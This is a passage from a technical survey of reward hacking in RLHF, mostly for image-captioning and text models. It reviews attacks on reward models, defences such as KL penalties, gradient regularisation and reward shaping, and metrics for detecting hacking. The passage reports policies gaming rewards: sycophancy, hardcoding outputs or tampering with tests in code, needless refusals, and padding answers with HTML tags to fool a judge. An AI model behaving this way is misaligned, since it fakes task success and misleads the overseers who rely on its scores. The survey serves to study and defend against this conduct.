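Ma and colleagues treated every caption from the attacker as a negative without checking them, which was reasonable because nearly all were visibly broken. With a better policy, the same shortcut can backfire. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring layer on a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to rank human captions above the policy's captions for the same images. The layer scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance, and in every best-of-N test on captions it picked ones with more hallucinations. The human and policy captions differ in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the scoring layer can learn any of those differences.

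They got better results by checking the outputs first. For captions, they used CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of objects in the image. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, paired correct responses with wrong ones for the same prompt, and retrained the scoring layer on 3,462 of these pairs. Selecting captions with this layer lowered the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points compared with greedy decoding. Layers trained on human captions with artificial errors, such as a changed colour or number, did not produce this improvement.

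This was a mild version of the loop, since the policy had not trained against the reward and there was only one round. Both the labels and the final measure also came from CHAIR, so a scoring layer that favoured captions with fewer objects could look successful. The advantage did not carry over to training the policy, where one round of DPO lowered the hallucination rate from 44.6% to 41.4% with checked pairs and to 41.2% with random ones.

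Accuracy on VL-RewardBench also fell, to 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the layers trained on artificial errors. A developer who kept only retraining rounds that raised benchmark accuracy would have rejected the version that selected the best captions. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of pairs but leave the question open.

### Adv-RM

Checking outputs by hand is expensive, and only some tasks have a list of objects or a known answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replace the check with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for responses that the target reward model R₁ scores highly and the second, R₂, scores very low. After putting both on a common scale, they reward the attacker as follows:

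- R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the average for the SFT model's responses to that prompt
- R₁ minus a large constant, otherwise

The weight λ is usually well above 1. With λ = 8, a response that scores 1.0 on R₁ and −2.0 on R₂ gets a reward of 17. A response that scores 2.5 and 1.5 gets −9.5, even though its R₁ score is higher. Training therefore steers the attacker towards text that only the target overrates, rather than text that both reward models score highly.

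A response counts as adversarial if R₁ scores it above the SFT average for the prompt and the disagreement R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the SFT model's responses. Each adversarial response enters the training data as the rejected half of a new pair, with a better-than-average SFT response as the preferred half.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement signals low quality, using a larger reward model as the oracle. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary SFT responses, too weak to be useful, but −0.70 among the attacker's responses. These results support the high threshold and suggest why an ensemble that penalises every small disagreement during training may mostly add noise.

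All of these experiments were on text. Human annotators confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models, while the strongest other attack on each model succeeded 18% to 24% of the time. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. A language model was less reliable than people at checking the attacks. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on one reward model, while the annotators confirmed 83%.

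Adding about 1,000 of the new pairs to the preference data and retraining made later reinforcement learning more stable. Policies stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Their best performance improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline. Accuracy on RewardBench, a text benchmark, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which does not reflect the difference in stability. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the attacker's responses are too similar. Two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as conventional training.

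Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses any bad response that both reward models overrate, a weakness it shares with ensembles. For image tasks, a developer could make R₂ more independent by giving reference captions to R₂ but not R₁, as Fact-RLHF does for its reward model, though nobody appears to have tried this with Adv-RM.

### Training on edited responses

A simpler attack edits existing responses and needs no policy. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied such attacks on reward models and on the models that rank search results, again on text only. Their training rule is that an edited response must not outscore the original. For a response y and its edited version y′, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

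L_total = L_reward + w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

The penalty is zero unless the edit raises the score.

They then attacked the trained reward models with a long search that edited a rejected response for up to 512 steps, stopping early if it outscored the preferred one. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. An inserted-sentence attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence to a good response raised its score.

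| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Natural-sounding word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.3 |
| On typos and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.8 |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.0 |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training against one attack gave partial or no protection against the others. In the models that rank search results, training on inserted sentences made typo attacks slightly more effective. The natural-sounding swaps, which a language model proposes, defeated every version at least 96% of the time, although the combined version raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 49 to 83. Of the four attacks, these swaps are also the closest to what a fluent policy would write.

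The combined version still helped under reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter policy on it and another on the ordinary reward model, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers. The first policy won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% with the weaker of two KL penalties, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% with the stronger. It also drifted less from its starting point. The gains are statistically significant but modest.

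### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate detector. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker attacks the reward model. A small network called the Auditor estimates, from the reward model's internal activations, the probability A that a response is genuine rather than an exploit. The Hacker's reward is R + λ log A, minus a KL penalty, so it has to find exploits that the Auditor misses. The Auditor keeps training on these exploits.

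The Auditor's negative examples are Hacker responses that score higher than the response people preferred. Their activations must also differ from the rejected response's in a direction unlike the usual one from the rejected response to the preferred one. This filter uses no outside check, but it produced an Auditor about as accurate as one trained on exploits that task-specific measures had confirmed.

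In the second stage, a new policy trains on a gated reward:

R_gated = R × A^γ

With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89, the Auditor's average estimate for genuine responses, keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21, the average for exploits, keeps 4%. Like length normalisation, the formula raises negative scores towards zero instead of lowering them, so developers would have to rescale a typical Bradley-Terry reward first.

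The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on text and code. The sycophancy test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means hardcoding expected outputs or tampering with the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) | Code passing held-out tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
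| PPO, ordinary reward | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| PPO, reward retrained on Hacker's outputs | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| PPO, gated reward | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The fourth row shows the plain attack-and-retrain loop, which reduced exploitation more than Adv-RM did but lost some helpfulness. The gated reward beat both on every measure. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy eventually learns to exploit a retrained reward model. But they retrained the reward model only once, so the comparison does not show the effect of further rounds.

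The Auditor could detect some exploits it had not been trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits, and one trained on length exploits detected sycophancy, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Transfer between code gaming and the other two was weaker, with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. Images add a further obstacle, because the Auditor can use only the information in the reward model's activations. If the vision encoder doesn't capture that the laptop is closed, no detector that reads those activations can detect that a caption describing it as open is false.

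### Attacking the image to train the policy

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, do use images, but their attack targets the policy's language habits. Their method, MBPO, has no learned reward model to repair and instead tries to make the policy rely less on those habits and more on the picture.

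MBPO starts with good answers that depend on the image. To find them, it compares how probable the answer o to a question q is with the real image I and with a blank one:

image information gain = log p(o | q, I) − log p(o | q, blank)

It then adds faint noise to the image over 20 steps, each chosen to make the good answer less probable. The policy answers the same question about the altered image, and that answer becomes the rejected response for the original image. In one example, Qwen2-VL-7B was asked to name the historical landmarks in a picture. With adversarial noise, it named the Colosseum and the Pantheon, the kind of fluent guess that training should discourage. It said only that there was a castle when the noise was random.

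The policy trains with a variant of GRPO on 10,000 of these pairs, with a fixed reward of 2 for the good answer and 0 for the rejected one. Training also includes about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions, for which the policy writes its own answers and a rule checks them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object changed as follows:

- no extra training: 14.1%
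- pairs made with random noise: 12.4%
- pairs made with adversarial noise: 7.5%
- checked questions only: 9.1%
- adversarial pairs and checked questions: 6.4%

The adversarial noise mattered. A second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, showed the same pattern with smaller gains, but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench did not improve (34% before, 35% after). None of these measures shows whether the descriptions became less complete.

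Training on MBPO's pairs changes the policy but doesn't fix the flaws in any reward model used later. Developers could in principle train a reward model on the same pairs, since the rejected answers are plausible without the image. But the good answers come from an existing dataset and the rejected ones from the policy, so the reward model might learn to tell the two sources apart, as happened to Li, Fan and colleagues.

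### How many rounds to run

The published loops run for only a few rounds. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two, when their attack no longer worked and a further round brought little gain. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied a related process, collecting new preferences on the latest policy's outputs. They trained small text models and used a larger reward model in place of human raters. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

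Two of their findings apply to the attack loop. Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data, presumably because old flaws can otherwise return. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited a reward.

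Some methods for image and video generation update the reward model while the generator trains, rather than in separate rounds. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the two together, using high-quality reference images as positives and generated images as negatives. *CoRe* (2026) repeatedly refits the reward model on a video generator's current samples, on the grounds that a generator can exploit a fixed reward within a few hundred updates. Applying the first design to captioning would need care, since it would label all of the policy's captions as negatives, including the good ones.

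A stopping rule is more useful than a fixed number of rounds. Before the first round, a developer can set a budget for the attack and decide who will check its 100 highest-scoring outputs. After each round, the developer attacks again from several random seeds and records the share of bad outputs and the reward model's agreement with people on ordinary captions. It makes sense to stop when the share of bad outputs levels off, or earlier if agreement starts to fall.

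### What a failed attack shows

If none of the 100 outputs is bad, the true rate of bad outputs among that attacker's high-scoring outputs is probably below about 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. This estimate applies only to that attacker, because a different policy, or the same one after longer training, may write quite different text.

An attack can also fail because it is weak. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model for three times the optimal number of steps, the policy found exploits for 8% of test prompts. Adv-RM found exploits for all of them against the same reward model. Tamber and colleagues likewise found that reward models look much more robust when the attacker is allowed fewer edits. Adv-RM's failure after two rounds has at least two possible explanations. The reward model may have no serious flaws left,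 or the second reward model may share its remaining flaws.

A useful control is to run the same attack on the original reward model, where it should succeed. If it fails there, its failure on the repaired model is not evidence that the repair worked. The attack should also run for at least as many steps as the planned training, with a KL penalty no stronger than the one planned, because otherwise the real policy will be optimised further than the attacker was.

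## Limiting how far the policy can exploit the reward

A reward model that has survived several attacks probably still has undiscovered flaws, so developers also limit how far training can push the policy towards exploiting them. They usually use a KL penalty, and researchers have proposed several alternatives and additions. The main studies of these methods used text or simulated control tasks, not images.

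### The KL penalty

With a penalty of strength β, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT model. The best possible policy has a simple form, which Luo and colleagues used for their predictions about robots. For an image I and prompt x, it gives each response y the probability

π*(y | I, x) = π_ref(y | I, x) · exp( r(I, x, y)/β ) / Z

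where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the SFT model writes only two captions for the photograph of the sleeping dog. The true one has a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0.6. The false one, which mentions a cup of coffee, has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9. With β = 0.1, the two weights are 0.8 × e⁶ ≈ 323 and 0.2 × e⁹ ≈ 1,621, so the false caption's probability rises to 83%. With β = 1, the weights are 1.46 and 0.49, and the false caption's probability rises to 25%.

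No value of β brings the false caption below its original 20%, because it still has the highest reward. The penalty slows exploitation without correcting the reward, and it slows useful learning just as much. If the two rewards were swapped, the true caption would reach 99% with β = 0.1 but only 84% with β = 1.

In their text experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Other studies report clear benefits. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the responses. The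 findings are compatible, since a penalty that acts like early stopping will still help a run that would otherwise go on too long.

Developers have to choose β. The proxy reward climbs while the oracle's ratings fall if β is too small, but if it is too large, the trained captioner writes much the same captions as the SFT model, including the same hallucinations. The penalty also takes some compute because the SFT model has to process every response.

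### Gradient regularisation

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point even where the reward is accurate further away. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead try to guide training towards responses that the reward model scores accurately. Measuring that accuracy directly would take new preference labels, so they use the flatness of the optimum as a substitute. Their argument has three steps:

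1. The gradient shows how steeply the average reward changes with the policy's weights. Penalising its size favours flat optima, where small changes to the weights barely alter the reward.
2. At a flat optimum, similar responses are unlikely to receive very different rewards.
3. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a large difference in their rewards must be partly an error.

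The third step gives a lower bound on the reward model's error:

excess Bradley-Terry loss ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

P is the probability that two responses from the policy are within a distance δ of each other but differ in reward by more than K. L is the fastest rate at which true quality can change with distance, so the true quality of two such responses can differ by at most Lδ. If K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.013. A flatter optimum removes this source of error by reducing P, but the reward model may still be wrong for other reasons.

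The derivation assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, which text does not have. It also assumes gradual change, which is doubtful for captions. "A closed laptop" and "an open laptop" are nearly the same phrase, but only one is true of the photograph. A reward model that ignores the image might score them equally, which would make the reward flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat but incorrect optimum and even cause reward hacking, although they did not encounter a case.

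#### Reference resets

Training can reach flatter optima indirectly by keeping the KL penalty but periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this should only weaken the penalty. Each period multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β) again, so the optimum after i periods is the same as with a single penalty of β/i. In the two-caption example, ten periods with β = 1 would bring the false caption's probability to 83%, the same as with β = 0.1.

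In practice, no fixed penalty matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to summarise forum posts, with a larger reward model as the oracle. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.2% with a fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. Resets made no difference for one of the four models tested (82.5% without, 82.0% with). Between resets, the gradient and the reward model's error on the policy's current outputs shrank together, but only after the reward had levelled off. A developer who resets as soon as the reward stops rising would therefore lose much of the benefit, but waiting longer takes many more training steps.

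#### The finite-difference estimate

Penalising the gradient directly would normally require second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues estimate the effect from two ordinary gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a small step ε along g₁ and compute the gradient g₂ there, using the same responses and rewards.
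3. Restore the weights and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

Where the loss is nearly flat, g₁ and g₂ are almost equal, so the correction is small. γ controls the correction's strength. In experiments on mathematics, computing the second gradient lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

The table gives results for policies with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The first three columns show win rates, in percent, against reference responses on general instructions. The last two show accuracy on school mathematics problems. For these problems, a small language model provided the training reward by comparing each answer with the correct one.

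| Training | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

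Without regularisation, the maths policies learned to raise the judge's scores by adding brackets and HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Gradient regularisation did best in every column. The maths results are the stronger evidence because they were checked against exact answers. On the instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the trained policies, so those win rates could partly reflect policies exploiting its preferences.

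When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with three reward models, the method helped most with the weaker ones. With the most accurate one, reference resets did slightly better than the method. All of these tests used only text.

The main setting is γ. In an unregularised maths run, the gradient grew as accuracy collapsed, so a growing gradient suggests that γ is too low. A reward that barely rises suggests that γ is too high. A small gradient does not prove that the policy is behaving well, since a flat but incorrect optimum would also have one.

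### Reward shaping and clipping

Reward shaping passes the reward model's score through a fixed function before the policy trains on it. Fu and colleagues argue that the result should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. Very large rewards often come from exploits. They also destabilise the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

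r_shaped = σ( r(y) − r(y_ref) )

where y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that y beats the reference. A response two points above the reference gets 0.88, and one six points above gets 0.998, so a policy gains little by pushing an already high score higher.

PAR never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt. In the example of the two captions, with the true caption as the reference, the true caption gets a shaped reward of 0.50 and the false one gets 0.57. With β = 0.1, the policy then gives the false caption a probability of 34% instead of 83%, but raising β to about 0.4 would have had the same effect. Shaping has an advantage over a stronger KL penalty because it mainly reduces the influence of very high scores and still rewards small improvements near the reference.

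Fu and colleagues compared several functions by training a 2-billion-parameter text model with PPO. A larger language model then compared its responses with those of the SFT model. After one pass through the data, the policies' win rates, adjusted for length, were:

- unshaped reward: 0.1%
- clipping to within one standard deviation of the running average: 0.0%
- log-sigmoid of the centred reward: 47.6%
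- rescaling by the running minimum and maximum: 67.0%
- PAR: 70.8%

Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running average. As the policy finds exploits, the average rises, and so does the ceiling. A fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking in a separate test.

PAR helped less under GRPO than under PPO; GRPO has no critic to stabilise. The standard form of GRPO also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which would widen the gaps between scores that PAR had compressed. Much of the newer work on images uses GRPO, so PAR seems unlikely to help as much there as it did under PPO.

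The developer chooses where the function is steepest and where it levels off. If it levels off too late, the policy exploits the reward much as before. If it levels off too early, good and excellent captions get nearly the same reward, and learning stalls. A function that started flat and then rose abruptly led to slow early progress, then reward hacking. PAR needs at least one reference response per prompt, and one was enough in Fu and colleagues' tests.

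Subtracting a length penalty from the reward is another form of shaping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods such as DPO. The correction changed the win rate the policies reached at a given KL divergence, but did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Early stopping

Early stopping means saving checkpoints during training and keeping the one that scores best on a measure the policy is not trained to maximise. For a captioner, the measure could be a judge from a different model family or an object check on images outside the training set. It has to cover omissions as well as hallucinations.

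Fu and colleagues suggest stopping PAR training when the training reward begins to level off. In their runs, the policy's win rate was still high at that point, so a developer could decide when to stop without an outside judge. This worked because quality and reward rose together for some time. It would fail for a policy like the one Yao and colleagues trained on a reward that favoured refusals, whose answers were rated below the SFT model's throughout training.

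The developer has to choose how to measure quality, how often to check it and how many poor results to tolerate before stopping. Fu and colleagues checked ten times per pass through the data. If the best checkpoint is the last one, training probably stopped too soon. If quality has already fallen steeply by the second check, the checks are too far apart. The main extra work is generating and judging a fresh set of captions at each check.

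Choosing among checkpoints also exploits errors in the held-out measure. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 3 points better than it is. Developers therefore need a separate set of images for the final evaluation.

### Refreshing the reward model

Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model, as in the rounds that Wolf and colleagues studied, is expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a small part of the reward model at every training step without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states:

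1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and R2M stores its final-layer hidden states.
2. A small attention module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the response. The share of the original representation shrinks as training goes on.
3. The combined representation determines the reward, and the policy updates.
4. In each group, the highest-scoring response becomes the preferred half of a new pair and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected half. R2M trains the attention module and the scoring layer on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a second term that widens the differences between scores.

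Huang and colleagues tested R2M on text. With an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark was 28.4% with a fixed reward model and 34.5% with R2M. Retraining only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the policy's states supplied useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

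Step 4 is the weak point because the reward model labels its own training data. If the caption with the invented cup gets the highest score in its group, R2M marks it as preferred and trains the reward model to favour it more. Higher accuracy on ordinary preference pairs would not rule this out. With images, the hidden states could also pass the policy's visual errors to the reward model.

Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can come to share blind spots, and that outside preference data is needed to prevent this. A developer training a captioner could regularly add a few human-checked preference pairs.

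Refreshing the reward model requires choosing how often to do it and where to get the labels. If the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of human-labelled captions from recent checkpoints falls while the training reward rises, the refreshes are too rare or the labels are wrong. R2M adds little compute, since most of the reward model stays frozen, but it needs access to the policy's internals. Any refresh also changes the scale of the scores, so rewards from different stages of training are no longer comparable and a plateau is harder to interpret.

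### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

Another approach accepts that the true reward is unknown and optimises the policy for the worst case in a set of plausible rewards. The ensembles and pessimistic reward models described earlier apply similar caution when scoring responses. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, combine it with an ordinary objective:

J(π) = λ · J_nominal(π) + (1 − λ) · min over r in R of J_r(π)

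J_r(π) is the average reward under r, minus a KL penalty. R is a set of rewards from a model with five scoring heads, each of which outputs a score and an uncertainty estimate. The nominal reward comes from the most confident head. The objective reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when λ = 1 and includes only the worst case when λ = 0.

Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter text model and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. After 800 steps, average accuracy was 2.4 points higher with λ = 0.4 than with ordinary training, and 2.0 points higher with λ = 0.6. These mixtures also usually beat the pure worst case early in training. A policy that has to satisfy every reward may be mediocre under all of them, and a single badly trained head can block a real improvement.

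Training on the lowest of the heads' scores gave better results than training on the highest in 12 of 16 benchmark tests. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because a prompt usually has many good answers, so a policy that misses one can still find another. An image also has many good captions, but a reward that scores every uncertain detail low could teach the policy to leave out small or unusual objects.

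#### Rewards correlated with the proxy

The five heads share most of their network and may all miss the same flaw. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a much larger set, which contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy is ρ on the starting policy's outputs. After rescaling the proxy R to have a mean of zero and a variance of one on those outputs, they derive the worst case exactly:

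worst-case change in true reward = ρ · E − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E²)

E is the average of R under the new policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. Suppose E = 1 and χ² = 2. If ρ = 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.46 standard deviations. If ρ = 0.4, it could fall by up to 0.52, so the method would keep the starting policy because its worst-case change is zero.

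The guarantee assumes that ρ is known and positive, and that the new policy produces only outputs that the starting policy could produce. The first assumption fails for the two captions in the earlier example, where the proxy ranks the false caption first and the correlation is −1. The second is needed because the correlation does not constrain the true reward of other outputs, which could be arbitrarily bad.

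The bound can also be far too cautious. Suppose training moves all of the policy's probability to a kind of caption that made up 1% of its original output. Then χ² is 99. Even if those captions average two standard deviations above the mean and ρ is 0.9, the worst-case change is about −2.4. The captions might be excellent, but the method would avoid them because they score very badly under some reward in the set.

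Liu and colleagues tested the method on four control simulators and one text task. In a small simulated garden, where an agent waters tomatoes, the starting policy had a true reward of 5.96. Training raised this to 8.24 with ρ = 0.4, but lowered it to 0.13 with ρ = 0.1 and to 0.37 with ρ = 0.9. Perfect optimisation would not produce a policy with a worse worst case than the starting policy, so errors in estimating the divergence probably contributed to the two failures.

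On the text task, Liu and colleagues' method raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.32, compared with 16.12 for an ensemble. A simpler method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reached 16.51. Liu and colleagues' method had the better worst case, but being more conservative lowered its true reward somewhat.

A developer can estimate ρ by having people rate a sample of the SFT model's captions and correlating the ratings with the proxy. With 200 captions and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.39 to 0.60, and the lower end is the cautious choice. At a correlation of 0.4, which is typical of the caption metrics that Kreiss and colleagues tested, the worst-case change is positive only when E is more than about 0.92 times √χ², which leaves little room for training to improve the captions.

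## Measuring reward hacking during and after training

None of these limits guarantees a sound policy, so developers also have to measure what the policy is learning. They cannot use the reward curve for this, because it rises whether the policy is getting better at describing images or at exploiting the scorer.

At each checkpoint, a developer can run the policy on a fixed set of images outside the training data and record several things beside the reward:

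- the oracle's score for the same answers
- hallucinations and omissions, counted separately
- average length and the share of refusals
- the KL divergence from the SFT model
- the answers with the highest rewards, for someone to read

Yao and colleagues count all refusals and, separately, stock refusals of at most 20 tokens. A rise in stock refusals suggests that the policy is collapsing onto a single phrase. Such counts take almost no compute, but a change in them does not always indicate a fault. For example, captions may grow longer because they have become more complete.

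### Four measures of reward hacking

Yao and colleagues compare the trained policy's answers with the SFT model's answers to the same questions. Their oracle is a large vision-language model, which also sees the image and a reference answer. In one prompt, it decides whether the trained policy's answer is a hack, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply that ignores the question. In another, it sees both answers and scores each from 0 to 10. They derive four measures from these judgements:

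- **Reward hacking rate (RHR):** the share of the trained policy's answers that the oracle classifies as hacks.
- **Newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR):** the same share, counted only over questions where the proxy reward is higher for the trained policy's answer than for the SFT model's.
- **Reward-oracle gap (ROG):** the average of the trained policy's score minus the SFT model's score. Despite its name, it does not include the proxy reward.
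- **Worse rate (WR):** the share of questions on which the trained policy scores lower than the SFT model.

Suppose a trained policy answers 1,000 questions and 300 of the answers are hacks, so the RHR is 30%. The proxy prefers the trained policy's answer on 400 questions, and 180 of those answers are hacks, so the NRFR is 45%. Suppose also that 550 answers score one point higher than the SFT model's, 150 score the same and 300 score 1.5 points lower. The average score improves, with an ROG of (550 − 450)/1,000 = +0.1, even though 300 answers are worse, which makes the WR 30%.

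The worse rate (WR) should be compared with a baseline, because two answers sampled from the same model seldom get identical scores. If 20% of such pairs tie, about 40% of the second answers will score lower than the first by chance. Compared with that baseline, a WR of 30% looks like progress. Developers can find the baseline by sampling the SFT model twice and comparing the two sets of answers.

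### Whether a high NRFR shows new failures

When the NRFR exceeds the RHR, Yao and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning has created new failures instead of only preserving old ones. The definition doesn't support this inference, because it doesn't take into account whether the SFT model's answer was sound.

In the example, hacks make up 45% of the answers whose reward rose and 20% of the other 600, so the proxy tends to favour hacks. But the SFT model may already have hacked the same questions. For example, Yao and colleagues' refusal-friendly reward subtracts 0.01 per word, so a policy that cuts a needless refusal from 60 words to 20 gains 0.4 points. The shortened refusal counts towards the NRFR, even though the SFT model had already refused needlessly.

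The table shows two invented runs. Both have an RHR of 30% and an NRFR of 45%.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks before training | 140 | 340 |
| Hacks that training removed | 40 | 60 |
| New hacks, where the SFT answer was sound | 200 | 20 |
| Hacks after training | 300 | 300 |

Hacking more than doubled in run A and declined in run B. New failures can also appear without any excess in the NRFR, for example if a bad behaviour spreads to questions where the proxy does not reward it.

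One remedy is to have the oracle classify the SFT model's answers too, then compare the number of new hacks with the number removed. If training made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, shows whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. Yao and colleagues give no hacking rate for the SFT model. Their pairwise scores, which fell below the SFT model's in the refusal-friendly run, are better evidence of new failures.

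Small excesses may also be noise. The smaller test set has 320 questions, and if the proxy preferred the trained policy on 40% of them, an NRFR of 45% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

### Asking about absent objects

Adversarial questions can show that a policy has come to rely less on the image, even if ordinary test questions don't. Models never trained on a flawed reward also fail adversarial questions, so a failure points to reward hacking only if the SFT model does better on the same items. A stronger control is a second policy trained from the same SFT model, for the same number of steps, on a trusted reward. Luo and colleagues used this control, with the simulator's record of task completion as the trusted reward.

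POPE, which asks yes/no questions about objects in images, is one such test. According to *ESC* (2026), the COCO version has 9,000 questions about 500 images, divided equally among three ways of choosing the absent objects: random objects, common objects, and, in the adversarial set, objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. For a picture of a dog on a sofa, an adversarial question might ask about an absent cushion.

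Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested nine open models on 200 questions of each kind. Pixtral-12B's accuracy fell from 85.0% on the random set to 72.5% on the adversarial set, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 57% to 69.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy hardly changed (87.0% and 86.0%), but it answered "yes" only about 38% of the time even though "yes" was correct for half the questions. A policy that has learned to answer "no" when in doubt can therefore look robust on the adversarial set, so evaluations should report the share of "yes" answers alongside accuracy.

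A failure on the adversarial set shows that the policy infers objects from others that usually appear with them. It could have learned this from ordinary photographs and captions before reinforcement learning. *DEEPO* (2026) reports POPE scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B of 81.3% before further training, 82.2% after SFT and 83.7% after GRPO. The GRPO model still got about one question in six wrong, but the earlier versions made at least as many errors. Hong and Quan measured 86.3% for the original model, and this difference between the two papers is larger than the effect of GRPO. A developer therefore has to test the models from before and after GRPO in the same set-up.

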